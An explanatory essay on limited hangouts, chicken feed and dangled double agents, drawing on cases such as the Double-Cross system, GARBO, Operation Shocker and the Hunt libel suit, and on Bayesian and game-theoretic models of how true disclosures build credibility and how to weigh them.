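# Limited hangouts, chicken feed and dangled agents: how true disclosures protect larger secrets, and how to judge them

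## What limited hangouts, chicken feed and dangles are

In a limited hangout, a government or company publicly admits part of the truth so that people stop looking for the rest. Chicken feed, or feed material, is genuine information, usually of low value, that an intelligence service passes to an adversary to make an agent it controls believable. A dangle is a person who volunteers to one intelligence service while staying loyal to the service that sent him.

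Limited hangouts, chicken feed and dangles have the same basic structure. A discloser faces an audience that can check only some of his claims. He gives up a true item to shield a larger fact, the protected secret. Suppose a ministry under investigation admits that a junior official destroyed a file. Investigators can confirm the destruction, but they cannot easily find out who ordered it, and the order is the protected secret. With agents, the protected secret is often that the volunteer's own service told him to volunteer.

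### Why a truth and not a lie

A true item survives checking, whereas a false story fails once somebody checks it, and the audience then doubts everything else the speaker has said. When a source has been right about five things the audience could verify, the audience also tends to believe a sixth that it can't.

In *Observations on the Double Agent*, a 1962 CIA article that the agency released in 1994, Begoum describes how services build up this credit in a planned order. The service running a double agent first passes "build-up material" through him to raise his standing with the other side. It sends deceptive reports later, when the other side will receive them better because of that standing. Begoum thought the Soviet services were especially patient at this and would sacrifice information valuable enough to mislead the other side about an important double agent and create confidence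 in him.

An institution under investigation, by contrast, usually wants the questions to stop. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with security clearances, calls the limited hangout a "non-confession". The agency or politician releases a sensational but fairly harmless story and appears to disclose everything, and the public moves on. This works as long as people feel they have their answer, even if they don't trust the discloser about anything else. A limited hangout therefore fails when someone keeps asking, while feed material can fail much later, when the adversary finds that the reports it helped make credible were false.

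Silence also carries less legal risk than a false statement. Rawson (2013), in *Words of Watergate*, reprints a conversation of 21 March 1973 about testimony. John Dean, the White House counsel, warned that the risk of perjury was very high, and President Nixon advised saying "I can't recall". Pretending to forget is still lying, but a prosecutor will find it hard to disprove.

### The vocabulary of agents

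In an invented case, an officer from the signals branch of service A enters an embassy of country B and offers to spy. To B's intelligence service he is a walk-in, a volunteer who approaches a foreign service uninvited. If A sent him, he is also a dangle, but B does not know when he arrives whether A did. B cannot simply turn such people away, because, as Begoum wrote, volunteers had made some of the best American operations possible.

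The officer brings feed material, a genuine manual for a radio that A is about to retire. B recruits him, and from then on he deals with both services while following A's orders to hide from B that A directs him. He has become a double agent, whom Begoum defines as someone who works clandestinely for two services and "wittingly withholds significant information from one on the instructions of the other". The definition requires him to withhold information but not to lie, so he could meet it without telling B anything false about A's radios. Begoum also allows for an unwitting double agent, whom one side manipulates without his knowledge, but calls him "an extremely rare bird". Begoum excludes peddlers and fabricators, who work only for themselves, and distinguishes the double agent from the penetration, or mole, who normally holds a staff post inside the service he betrays.

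"Controlled source" is a wider term for any source whose reporting the adversary directs. If B had recruited an honest volunteer, and A had caught him and forced him to keep sending reports, he too would be a controlled source. Begoum defines control as a case officer's capacity to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour by physical or psychological leverage, and warns against treating it as all or nothing. Some captured wartime agents who appeared to be cooperating managed to signal to their own services that they were under duress.

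Bona fides are the evidence that a source is who he says he is and acts for the reasons he gives. The officer's identity papers and his accurate account of his branch's work support his claim about who he is. They do little to show why he came, and Begoum considered motive harder to establish. To establish it, B needs independent collateral, meaning evidence that neither the source nor his controller could have shaped. B would have such evidence if another of its agents, unknown to A, reported that the signals branch had lent this officer to a deception unit. The radio manual does not count as independent collateral, even if it is genuine, because A chose it.

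Two of Begoum's variations complicate this picture. In a "stake-out", service A works out which people service B is likely to approach, recruits them first and waits. B then believes that it found the source itself, so being suspicious of volunteers doesn't protect it. In the other variation, an agent confesses that he works for the military service of a Soviet satellite state. The confession is true and appears to expose him, but it leaves out the more important fact that the KGB controls him, which the KGB has also hidden from the satellite service.

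### Who discloses, and what they give up

The disclosure may come from an institution under scrutiny or an agent in contact with an adversary. Either may give up facts, people or operations that are already compromised. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the discloser gives up | An institution under scrutiny | An agent in contact with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | An agency hands over accurate records of a minor abuse | A double agent passes genuine documents of low value |
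| People | Officials name a subordinate, who takes the blame | A dangle identifies a colleague whom his service is ready to lose |
| Operations already lost | A service acknowledges a programme that newspapers are about to expose | A double agent betrays a network that his service knows to be finished |

Disclosers lose least by revealing operations that are already lost, and an audience that does not know this may give them full credit for the disclosure. Begoum describes a Soviet practice in which a provocateur worked for a Western service for a year or two, then returned home and denounced his former handlers on the radio and in press interviews. The Soviets did this more often when the operation was coming to an end anyway.

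Giving up a person is riskier, because he can object or retaliate by revealing secrets of his own. The best-known definition of the limited hangout comes from a story about such a sacrifice.

### Marchetti's definition and the Hunt case

Victor Marchetti had spent 14 years at the CIA, the last three as staff assistant to Richard Helms, one of its most senior officials. By 1978 he was a freelance writer, and the CIA had obtained an injunction to stop him publishing secrets he had learned there. Marchetti (1978), in *CIA to Admit Hunt Involvement in Kennedy Slaying*, called the limited hangout "spy jargon for a favorite and frequently used gimmick of the clandestine professionals". He wrote that when their secrecy has failed and they can no longer rely on a cover story, they admit or even volunteer some of the truth while still withholding "the key and damaging facts in the case". The public,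 he added, is usually too intrigued by the news to look further. On this account, volunteering information does not show that someone is candid.

Marchetti's article appeared on 14 August 1978 in the *Spotlight*, the weekly of Liberty Lobby, a right-wing group in Washington. He alleged that the CIA had decided, at a meeting at its headquarters that March, to stage a limited hangout before the House committee then reinvestigating the Kennedy assassination. He said the agency would "admit" that E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer imprisoned for the Watergate burglary, had taken part in the conspiracy. The supposed proof was a 1966 CIA memorandum about the need to explain Hunt's presence in Dallas on the day of the murder. Hunt sued Liberty Lobby for libel.

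The appeal court's ruling, *E. Howard Hunt, Jr., Plaintiff-appellee, v. Liberty Lobby* (Henderson, 1983), sets out the evidence. Liberty Lobby conceded that Hunt was not in Dallas, which settled the murder charge but not the alleged plan to frame him. Three CIA officials swore that they had searched the files and had not found the alleged memorandum. Their affidavits are weak supporting evidence because the accused agency was searching its own records. The House committee's finding is stronger evidence. The committee called the rumour of a memorandum "not founded on fact" and found nothing to contradict Hunt's sworn denial, which is hard to reconcile with a CIA plan to expose him at the committee's own hearings.

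The first jury awarded Hunt $650,000. Henderson held that the evidence could support the verdict but ordered a new trial because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly on the law. In 1985 a second jury found for Liberty Lobby, and in 1987 Judge Kravitch upheld the result. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Loses Libel Suit Over Article on Kennedy Death*, one juror said the panel had seen no evidence of malice. On that juror's account, the verdict concerned the publisher's state of mind and did not vindicate the story.

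*Should We Believe Victor Marchetti?, Part Two* (Litwin, 2025), a sceptic's examination of the affair, traces the claims to William Corson, a former Marine officer turned magazine correspondent, and A. J. Weberman, co-author of a book on the assassination. Corson reportedly denied under oath that he was the source. Litwin calls the memorandum story a hoax, though he cannot say who started it. He also shows that a copy of the article in the government's Kennedy records circulates as a leaked CIA analysis, although its markings identify it as an exhibit from Hunt's lawsuit. Marchetti's definition remains a useful description of a tactic, but there is no good evidence for the example he gave.

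### Whether the phrase began as spy jargon

There is little evidence that intelligence officers used the phrase before 1973. Marchetti wrote five years after H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, used it on the tape of 22 March 1973, and he cited no earlier use. He could have heard it during his career at the CIA, but by 1978 he could also have picked it up from Watergate.

Rawson offers circumstantial evidence that the phrase came from the CIA. Nixon's aides borrowed CIA language, such as calling burglaries "covert operations", although Rawson doesn't list "limited hangout" among the borrowings. But Haldeman was answering Nixon's question whether to "let it hang out", and he could have coined the phrase on the spot from that everyday expression. Begoum, writing for intelligence officers eleven years earlier, described the passing of true information in detail without using the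 phrase, but he was writing about agents rather than public scandals, so the omission is weak evidence that the phrase didn't yet exist. None of these writers shows that the phrase was in use before 1973, though the practice certainly was.

### Deliberate and honest incompleteness

In a limited hangout, someone discloses part of the truth but deliberately omits a fact they know is relevant, so that the audience will take the part for the whole. Every account leaves something out, usually for ordinary reasons. A witness may not know the missing fact, may have forgotten it, may not have seen that it mattered, or may have answered only the question asked. An official who blacks out half a page also withholds deliberately, but the reader can see the gap and ask about it.

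An honestly incomplete account and a deliberately incomplete one can use the same words, so anyone judging a disclosure has to look for evidence of what the discloser knew. Courts often do this. In the Hunt case the law required proof that the publisher knew the story was false or seriously doubted it, and Henderson wrote that without an admission a plaintiff must rely on circumstantial evidence. He cited a California case about a listing in *TV Guide*. A press release had announced a programme called "From Party Girl to Call Girl" with two guests, the author Pat Montandon and an anonymous prostitute. The magazine's staff cut the prostitute from the listing, which made Montandon look like the call girl. The court ruled against the magazine because its staff had the full release in front of them when they made the cut. If the release had named only Montandon, the same listing would have been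 an honest mistake. The court found reckless disregard for the truth, which is less than a plan to deceive.

Where no such document exists, the pattern of omissions may help. A speaker who is ignorant or forgetful should leave out facts that would have helped him as well as facts that hurt him. If every omission favours him, there is probably another cause, though it may be self-deception rather than deliberate concealment. Rawson quotes Dean's recollection that the president's men talked of "containing" Watergate and did not, at first, think of themselves as obstructing justice. Dean had an obvious interest in remembering it that way, but a man who has never thought of his conduct as a crime may leave it out of his account with little sense of hiding anything.

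People can also see a limited hangout in every incomplete disclosure. Marchetti's "classic example" was the Church Committee, the Senate's inquiry into the intelligence agencies, which he believed learned only what the CIA allowed it to discover. By that reasoning, even a damaging discovery is proof of the agency's control, and no finding could count against the theory. An accuser avoids this problem by naming the protected secret and showing, from evidence the discloser did not supply, that the discloser knew it.

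## How a service chooses the true secrets it gives away

Before a double agent can hand over a genuine secret, someone on his own side has to choose it, and someone else usually has to approve its release. The person choosing doesn't know exactly what the adversary can check, and the person approving may have to answer for the loss years later. These constraints affect what the adversary receives, so anyone judging an agent's material needs to know how services assemble it.

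American officers wrote down the procedure for running a double agent. Begoum's 1962 article ends with twenty rules, which overlap with the CIA's *Field Double Agent Guide* (1960), a manual for officers abroad that drew on two years of research into the agency's own cases. The fullest account of the procedure in use is Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), which describes how Britain ran captured German spies against Germany. Masterman, an Oxford historian, had chaired the committee that decided what those spies could send, and he wrote the book in 1945 as a secret internal report.

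### Estimating what the adversary knows and wants

A service first estimates what the adversary already knows, so that it can judge which truths would do little harm if revealed and which lies the adversary would catch. Masterman counted six sources from which the Germans could learn about wartime Britain: aerial reconnaissance, intercepted wireless traffic, prisoners of war, pre-war knowledge checked against newspapers, neutral embassies, and agents. The British claimed to control only the agents, so a single aerial photograph could expose a false report about an airfield.

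A service can overestimate or underestimate what its adversary knows. The British long assumed that Germany had uncaught spies in the country whose reports would expose any lies. They had some reason to, since a German consul in New Orleans had told one recruit, code-named HITTITE, to order late breakfasts at the Regent Palace Hotel until a contact approached him. The assumption turned out to be false, and Masterman thought the resulting caution had wasted good chances to deceive. A service that overestimates its adversary's knowledge will send more truth than it needs to. A long run of accurate reports may therefore show only that the service feared a check its adversary couldn't make.

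Begoum told officers to "mirror-read", which meant looking at the operation from the hostile service's side without assuming it shared their own motives and methods. The CIA warned that an officer who knew too little about the other country would keep guessing like an American.

The officer also has to work out what the adversary wants. A service that badly wants information on a subject tends to forgive an agent's errors and delays. The CIA noted that a poor report on an urgent subject might raise an agent's standing more than a sound report on a minor one. An officer who knows the adversary's priorities can therefore build up an agent while giving away less.

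The NCISA History website, which covers the Navy's investigative service, describes a Navy operation that began in 1980, when an investigator, Ron Olive, was surveying an electronics centre in Charleston for fraud. He noticed how much of its work concerned submarine communications, guessed that the Soviets would want that material, and proposed recruiting a civilian to pass them controlled information about it. He later changed the target to the East German service. The investigators interviewed several people under the pretext of a security survey before choosing Bill Tanner, who knew the subject and seemed likely to stay calm under pressure.

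### Staying within the agent's access

The item must also be one the agent could have obtained. Begoum warned against build-up material that "transcends the agent's access". The CIA had found that adversary services usually asked an agent how he had acquired each significant item and who his sub-sources were. In the early months they might also set him tasks on subjects they already knew well, to check his answers. Both Begoum and the CIA preferred to let agents collect material themselves, because an agent with a real job can answer questions about his sources truthfully, while one whose handlers give him finished reports has to invent the answers.

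The British took the same trouble. When the Germans told an agent to report on factories in Wolverhampton, his handlers sent him there if they could and sent a substitute if they couldn't. Whoever went had to be as careful of his own safety as a real spy. Masterman illustrated the reason with a man who falsely claims to have escaped to England through France and Spain. An interrogator asks him about the ferry at a certain river, and the man describes the ferry and its boatman. Anyone who had made the journey would have said there was no ferry and he had walked across a bridge.

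Real access creates a different difficulty. Begoum warned in his third rule against awakening "an appetite which cannot later be satisfied without giving away too much". The invented signals officer gave service B a genuine manual for a radio that service A was about to retire, so B will naturally ask next for the manual of the replacement. A must then either give up a secret that matters or leave B wondering why a man who could bring one manual can't bring the other.

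The CIA advised officers to identify early which subjects they could never release and to cut off the agent's access to them without his knowledge. An officer who acted too late might find the agent holding a finished report that he could not be allowed to send, and the agent might send it anyway. If the adversary learned which items the officer had cleared and which he had stopped, it would also learn what the Americans most wanted to protect.

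Masterman preferred to steer the Germans' questions. If they pressed an agent for details of troops in East Anglia, the agent could report rumours of important movements in Scotland and offer to go and look, which the Germans seldom refused.

Someone receiving such reports can watch for a source whose access shrinks, or who turns to other subjects, just as the questions reach something important. Honest sources also change jobs and follow rumours, so one such coincidence means little, but several in a row deserve an explanation.

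### Getting permission and keeping records

Begoum called a double agent "a condoned channel of communication with the enemy". He wanted officers to record exactly what classified information the agent passed, which department had cleared it, and when, and to get approval from headquarters before passing any deceptive material. He wrote that deception about the government's intentions usually needed approval at the national level, unlike deception about the service's own capabilities or its control of the agent.

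The CIA suggested that officers also log reports containing nothing classified. If the agent reported in writing, his officer was to make at least two copies before releasing the report and send one to headquarters. The log helped an officer notice if the agent had passed something without permission. It also let him compare the adversary's questions with the agent's answers and see the case as his opponent saw it. Clearance was hardest to get for build-up material, because another department often had to give up the secret. The American armed services agreed much more readily when the CIA could show a specific gain to national security.

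A service needs time to clear secrets for release, so an agent it controls may answer a harmless question at once and a sensitive one weeks later. An honest agent will show the same delay if he has to wait for a chance to copy a document. The delays suggest control only if they depend on how sensitive the material is, not on how hard it is to reach.

### Who approved the Double-Cross traffic

MI5, the British security service, housed, guarded and directed the captured German agents, but from January 1941 to May 1945 the Twenty Committee decided which secrets they could send. The committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross, met every week and answered to the W. Board, which included the directors of intelligence. Every message to the Germans needed written approval from a competent authority. Masterman thought MI5 could never have given that approval itself, because nobody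 would have let it go on running agents if it had told the Germans where an aircraft factory stood and they had bombed it the following week.

The committee's main job was to weigh the gain from each release against the loss. Masterman gives the example of an agent with some training in aeronautics whom the Germans ask about an aircraft. They know he could find out at least part of the answer, so silence would discredit him, but a full answer might do more harm than his work could ever justify. Deciding what he should say took both someone who knew the agent and someone who knew the aircraft. The committee also compared the agents' reports. If two agents contradicted each other on a fact the Germans could easily check, the Germans would distrust one or both. Reports that resembled each other too closely would also look suspicious.

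Masterman listed seven purposes for the system and put deception last. The Germans had less reason to build another network if controlled agents served them adequately. The agents also helped the British to catch new spies and to learn about German methods and codes. The British could infer German plans from the questions the agents were asked. If the Germans stopped asking about beach defences, they had given up the idea of invading. The agents' answers could also influence German plans. In 1943 an agent code-named BRONX replied to questions about gas warfare with a glowing account of British preparations, and implied that gas would help Britain more than Germany.

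Several of these purposes require no lies. Britain gained by knowing what the Germans were receiving, even when all of it was true. A source can therefore report accurately for years while under hostile control.

Masterman wrote that a new agent was a liability for months, and often years, because his reports had to be largely true before the Germans would trust him. But the British established many agents without giving away anything especially secret, and the Germans paid about £85,000 to maintain the network. Masterman was judging his own committee's work, but he did not expect later services to do as well, because Britain was cut off from the Continent for most of the period and secret sources, chiefly decrypted German messages, showed that Berlin believed the reports.

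The departments also disagreed about when to use the credibility they had built up. A naval officer would want to risk an agent at once if a false report might save a ship, while the MI5 officer who had spent years on that agent would want to keep him for something larger. Masterman favoured waiting, and the landings in France in June 1944 gave the British their largest opportunity.

### GARBO's late warning

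The agent GARBO was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who appeared to run a large network of informants in Britain, all of them invented by him and his British case officer. By 1944 the Germans trusted him, and the British needed that trust to last beyond the first day of the invasion. If an agent with so many sources failed to notice the invasion fleet leaving, he would look either incompetent or false.

His handlers therefore got permission for him to send a true warning that troops had left for the invasion. They timed it for a few hours before the first men reached the beaches, too late for the German army to use it. Early on 6 June the German wireless operator in Madrid did not answer the call. The warning got through later that morning, after the invasion had begun, and Pujol complained angrily to his German controllers about the delay. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion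 and that the main attack would fall on the Pas de Calais.

The warning was accurate, and its lateness appeared to be the Germans' own fault. An analyst reviewing GARBO's record needed to note whether each report was true, when it arrived, and what the army could still have done with it. Honest agents' warnings are often late too. But if a source's most valuable reports always arrive too late to use, their accuracy is weak evidence that he is honest.

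### Operation Shocker

Most British attempts to dangle a suitable recruit in front of the Germans failed. The FBI had better luck with the Soviets in 1959, when it asked Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant, to play volleyball at a YMCA near the White House. Boris Polikarpov, an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, played there on Thursdays. After six months he invited Cassidy to dinner. The journalist David Wise, who uncovered the case, told the story in a C-SPAN interview about his book *Cassidy's Run* (2000). He thought the Soviets never seriously suspected Cassidy because they believed they had found him themselves.

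Cassidy pretended to be a traitor for 21 years, and Wise says the whole operation lasted 23. From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the Army developed nerve gas. He was in charge of filing, so for most of that time he had a believable reason to see almost anything. According to Wise, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved every document he passed.

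The number of pages is uncertain. The interview transcript quotes Wise as saying 45,000, but publicity for his book gives 4,500. For the larger figure to be right, officials at the top of the Pentagon would have had to clear each of more than 2,000 pages a year, and Cassidy would have had to photograph much of this material and hide it in hollow artificial rocks. The smaller figure, a little over 200 pages a year, is easier to believe. The Army could probably settle the question, but it first told Wise that it had no record of the operation, then found a file and refused to release it.

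In the 1960s, after Cassidy had spent years passing genuine documents to the Soviets, the Joint Chiefs approved a deception in which he gave them the formula for a nerve agent called GJ. Publishers Weekly's review of *Cassidy's Run* describes the material he passed as partly genuine and partly fake, but according to Wise, GJ was real and very deadly. Scientists at Edgewood had rejected it because it was too unstable to store in a weapon. The Americans hoped the Soviets would waste years and a lot of money trying to make it work.

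Whether the plan helped the Soviet programme is in dispute. Penguin Random House, the book's publisher, calls the plan dangerous and says that it "could have spurred Moscow" to develop a nerve gas stronger than any other. Soviet chemists did go on to develop Novichok, which Vil Mirzayanov, a scientist from the programme, described as far more powerful than anything the Americans had. But the Soviet Union already had its own nerve-gas programme, so this sequence doesn't show that the formula caused the research. The publisher claims only that the link is possible. To establish it, a historian would need Soviet records showing that chemists worked on GJ and that the work led towards Novichok.

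The plan was risky whether or not it contributed to Novichok. It worked only if Soviet chemists took GJ seriously and then failed to stabilise it, as the Americans had. If they had succeeded, the United States would have given them a weapon. Even if they failed, they might have learned something useful for other compounds, and Soviet officials might have spent more on nerve agents because the Americans seemed interested. The Joint Chiefs could have GJ's stability tested in an American laboratory but had no way to measure how good the Soviet chemists were.

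### Why KGB feed was thin

Chicken feed has to be good enough to convince an expert, but information that good can do real harm. Services look for items that are convincing but do little damage, such as details of equipment about to be retired or a warning that will arrive too late to be useful. The supply is limited, and a well-informed adversary will eventually ask for something better.

Officials who approve releases have personal reasons to be cautious. If a released secret does damage, an investigator can trace it to whoever approved it, but officials rarely get into trouble over a deception that never took place. The British dealt with this by giving the responsibility to very senior officers, and Masterman thought the work would have been impossible if they had refused it.

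Fear of blame seems to have severely limited how much true material the KGB gave away. In *Beautiful in Another Context* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, Alexander Orleans writes that by the 1980s, KGB officers running double agents worried that a superior might later judge the material they had passed too sensitive and punish them. He quotes Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, as saying that Soviet officers refused to "sign off on releasing" even a worthless document because they feared a tribunal would have them shot for treason a few months later.

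Ames isn't a neutral witness, because it suited him to describe Soviet feed as worthless. The first agents he sold to the KGB were men the CIA already knew were dangles, and he had told himself that this did no harm because they supplied only false information. But Orleans also draws on former CIA officers, who noticed that KGB-controlled volunteers usually claimed only occasional or indirect access to the subjects that mattered most. The KGB chose people who knew less partly because it feared that a staff officer sent as a dangle might really defect.

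This caution seems inconsistent with the Soviet readiness to sacrifice valuable information that Begoum reported in 1962. Practice may have changed over the next twenty years. Both descriptions could also be true, if Soviet leaders were willing to give up valuable information in exceptional cases while ordinary officers avoided the risk in routine ones.

The CIA came to suspect well-placed Soviet volunteers who produced little. The suspicion was reasonable, but the evidence was weak, because a genuine agent in Moscow might also hold back out of fear or save his best material until he was safely abroad. The test also depended on the KGB staying cautious about what it gave away, and in 1987 the KGB sent a staff officer with accurate and sensitive information.

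## How much a true but minor secret should change your mind

The CIA's suspicion of well-placed volunteers who produced little depended on how likely a genuine Soviet officer was to bring so little and how likely a KGB dangle was to do the same. Anyone judging a disclosure needs the same two probabilities. Both genuine and controlled sources hand over true items, so a true item is evidence that a source is genuine only if a genuine source was more likely to provide it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the disclosure from a genuine source divided by its probability from a controlled one.

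### The calculation

Suppose an officer thinks a volunteer is 70% likely to be genuine and 30% likely to be a dangle. The volunteer hands over a minor secret that proves true. The officer estimates a 90% chance that a genuine source would provide such a secret and an 80% chance that a dangle would. The figures here and in the other worked examples below are invented.

Of 1,000 volunteers like this one, 700 would be genuine and 300 would be dangles. If 630 of the genuine volunteers and 240 of the dangles provide the secret, then 630 of the 870 who provide it, or about 72%, are genuine. Receiving the secret should therefore raise the officer's estimate that the volunteer is genuine only slightly, from 70% to about 72%.

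Now suppose the volunteer brings a secret that a dangle's service would almost never release. A genuine source would provide it with probability 0.3 and a dangle with probability 0.02. Out of the same 1,000 volunteers, 210 genuine ones and 6 dangles provide it, so the estimate rises to about 97%. Most genuine sources can't get hold of such a secret, but the estimate still rises because they are 15 times as likely as dangles to provide it.

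Odds give the same answers more quickly. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. The minor secret has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the odds to about 2.63. The valuable secret has a ratio of 15, which raises them to 35. The economist Paul Milgrom also states the rule in odds. His *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Neutral news leaves every estimate unchanged, and the minor secret is close to neutral.

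The officer can learn more when the volunteer fails to bring the minor secret. In this example, 70 genuine volunteers and 60 dangles come without it, so its absence lowers the estimated chance that the volunteer is genuine from 70% to about 54%. The absence of the valuable secret lowers that chance only to about 63%, because most genuine sources can't provide the valuable secret. The CIA's evidence against unproductive volunteers was weak for the same reason.

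### Ten true reports from one controller

If the volunteer brings ten minor secrets, the officer may be tempted to multiply the odds by 1.125 ten times. That would raise them from 2.33 to about 7.6, and the volunteer would seem 88% likely to be genuine.

That multiplication is valid only if, for each kind of source, the chance of providing one secret doesn't depend on whether he provided the others. A dangle's secrets don't meet this condition, because all ten follow from his service's decision to build him up with minor material. If the service makes that decision with probability 0.8 and then supplies everything, the chance of receiving all ten from a dangle is 0.8. By multiplying, the officer has put it at 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11.

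The answer also depends on why a genuine source might fail. If his job gives him steady access, he may provide all ten secrets with probability 0.9. The ratio is then 1.125 again, and ten secrets justify the same 72% estimate as one. But if he has to photograph documents while his colleagues are at lunch, each attempt may be a separate risk with a 0.9 chance of success. He would then succeed ten times in a row only about 35% of the time, while the dangle's service would provide all ten secrets 80% of the time. On those assumptions, ten successes in a row lower the estimate to about 50%.

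An analyst can make the same mistake with several sources. A German analyst who trusted a report more because two British-controlled agents agreed on it was counting the Twenty Committee's work twice.

### Why an enemy tells the truth

Listeners have no reason to heed a known enemy. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the standard result for zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, when sending a message does not itself affect either side's gains. In every equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the messages carry no information. If a message helped the listener, the enemy would stop sending it. An enemy can therefore mislead only listeners who think he may be a friend.

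*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how someone gains that kind of trust and when he benefits from exploiting it. The sender is either a friend, who wants the listener to decide well, or an enemy, who wants him to decide badly. In each round the sender reports a fact, and the listener acts on it and then learns whether it was true. Some rounds matter more than others. The friend always tells the truth. The enemy, as Morris (1997) summarises the theory, sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

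*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) uses a version that is easy to calculate, in which the fact is either 0 or 1 and the listener chooses any number between them. A listener who thinks there is a 30% chance that the report is a lie chooses a number 0.3 away from it. The enemy's score for each round is the square of the listener's error times the round's weight.

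In an example with two rounds, the minor one has weight 1, the major one has weight 10, and the sender is 70% likely to be a friend. An enemy who lies in the minor round scores at most 1 there. The listener then knows he is an enemy and chooses 0.5 in the major round whatever he reports, so the enemy scores another 10 × 0.5², or 2.5, for a total of at most 3.5. An enemy who tells the truth in the minor round scores nothing there, but the listener still thinks he is 70% likely to be a friend. His lie in the major round then produces an error of 0.7 and scores 10 × 0.7², or 4.9. Every enemy therefore tells the truth in the minor round, and the listener learns nothing from it about whether the sender is a friend.

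Increasing the weight of the first round changes the result:

| Weight of the first round (the second is 10) | Enemies who lie in the first round | Chance that a sender who told the truth in it is a friend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 70% |
| 4 | About 28% | 76% |
| 10 | About 74% | 90% |

At a weight of 4, some enemies have to lie at once while others wait. If all of them waited, one who lied at once would score 6.5 instead of 4.9. If all of them lied at once, the listener would trust anyone who had told the truth, and an enemy who waited could exploit that trust completely. The more an enemy loses by giving a true report, the better evidence the report is. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer applied this idea to defectors as "cost accounting".

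Ettinger and Jehiel tested a longer version in a Paris laboratory, mostly with undergraduates. The game had twenty rounds, and the fifth counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth, and the rest were people paid to mislead the receiver. In theory, only about 15% of human senders should tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth round. Four true reports should therefore raise the probability that the sender is a machine from 20% to about 62%.

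About 27% of the human senders waited for the fifth round to lie, and they earned more than the others. Ettinger and Jehiel think most receivers reasoned too simply. The receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, and seem to have treated each report as a separate coin toss. On that reasoning, a human sender would tell the truth four times in a row in only one game in sixteen, so four true reports in a row would make it 80% likely that the sender was a machine. This is the same error as multiplying the ten minor secrets.

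In the experiment, only 5% of human senders used the tactic when the game ended after the fifth round, and Ettinger and Jehiel could not fully explain why. The players learned after every round whether the report was true, whereas an intelligence service may wait years to find out. This delay helps an enemy, because he can lie more than once before anyone catches him.

Time will not necessarily expose a controlled source. Sergeant Cassidy lasted 21 years. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026), in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, model an agent whom two rival agencies have each coerced into working for them. They conclude that both agencies keep learning about him until the arrangement collapses. But they assume a game with a fixed end, and the approaching end helps cause the collapse. Cassidy also differed from their agent in that nobody had coerced him.

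### When silence counts as bad news

Sobel's enemy profits only when he finally lies, but a ministry staging a limited hangout may never need to lie. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel defines a lie by the accepted meaning of its words and deception by how the audience interprets the statement, so someone can deceive without lying.

Milgrom studied a speaker who can hide facts but can't falsify them. In his example, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report any of them or be as vague as he likes. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman tells the buyer everything that matters to the purchase, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Economists call the result unravelling.

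Suppose a ministry has a complete file on its own abuses, which number from zero to four, with each number equally likely. It can publish the file or withhold it, and it wants the public to believe it committed as few abuses as possible. If every ministry stayed silent, the public would assume the average, two, so a ministry with none or one would do better to publish. Once those have published, the public knows that a silent ministry has two, three or four abuses, an average of three, so a ministry with two publishes as well. The average among silent ministries is then 3.5, so a ministry with three also publishes. Only ministries with four abuses have no reason to publish, and the public correctly assumes that a silent ministry has four.

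By this reasoning, limited hangouts should fail because the public would assume the worst about what the ministry left out. Milgrom saw that the result needs an extreme assumption, that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer could not verify, but did not work out the consequences.

Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, explained in 1985 why unravelling stops in that case. An audience that doesn't know whether the speaker has any information can't tell concealment from ignorance. Suppose that 50 of 100 ministries never compiled a file, and that the other 50 include ten ministries at each of the five possible totals. The public can't tell which ministries have files, and it expects an average of two abuses from those without one.

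The ministries whose files show none, one or two abuses still publish. The twenty with three or four stay silent, along with the fifty that have nothing to publish. These seventy average about 2.4 abuses, so a ministry with three or four gains by staying silent, while one with two would lose. The public can't pick out the worst cases even though it understands exactly what is happening.

If only ten of the 100 ministries lacked a file, the others would publish if their file showed three abuses and stay silent only if it showed four. The public would then estimate that a silent ministry had about 3.3 abuses. An investigator can therefore make silence more damaging by finding out what the ministry knows, even without uncovering any abuses. A filing index or a list of who attended a meeting may be enough, as was the press release in the *TV Guide* case.

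A limited hangout usually combines a true admission with silence about other matters. In a variation of his model, Milgrom lets the buyer take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that nothing left out is better than the worst item he has heard. Similarly, if an inquiry has time for only three of ten files and the ministry chooses which, the inquiry should expect the other seven to be no better than the worst of those three. This reasoning requires the inquiry to know that there are ten files. If the ministry can plausibly claim to have only three, the inquiry faces Dye's problem again.

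### Who supplies the probabilities

The officer's 72% and 97% depend on four probabilities that are hard to estimate. A service can use its old cases to estimate how genuine sources behave, but some of the sources it recorded as genuine may have been controlled. It knows even less about dangles, because it has identified only the ones that failed. The successful ones are missing from its figures or, worse, counted as genuine.

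These errors affect some conclusions more than others. If dangles provide the minor secret with probability 0.7 rather than the officer's estimate of 0.8, his answer rises from 72% to 75%, and he has still learned little. But if they provide the valuable secret with probability 0.2 rather than 0.02, his answer falls from 97% to 78%. Very strong evidence usually depends on a very small probability, and a service has few cases from which to estimate one. It may also have missed some cases, so the CIA may believe the KGB never gives up such a secret only because it has never caught the KGB doing so.

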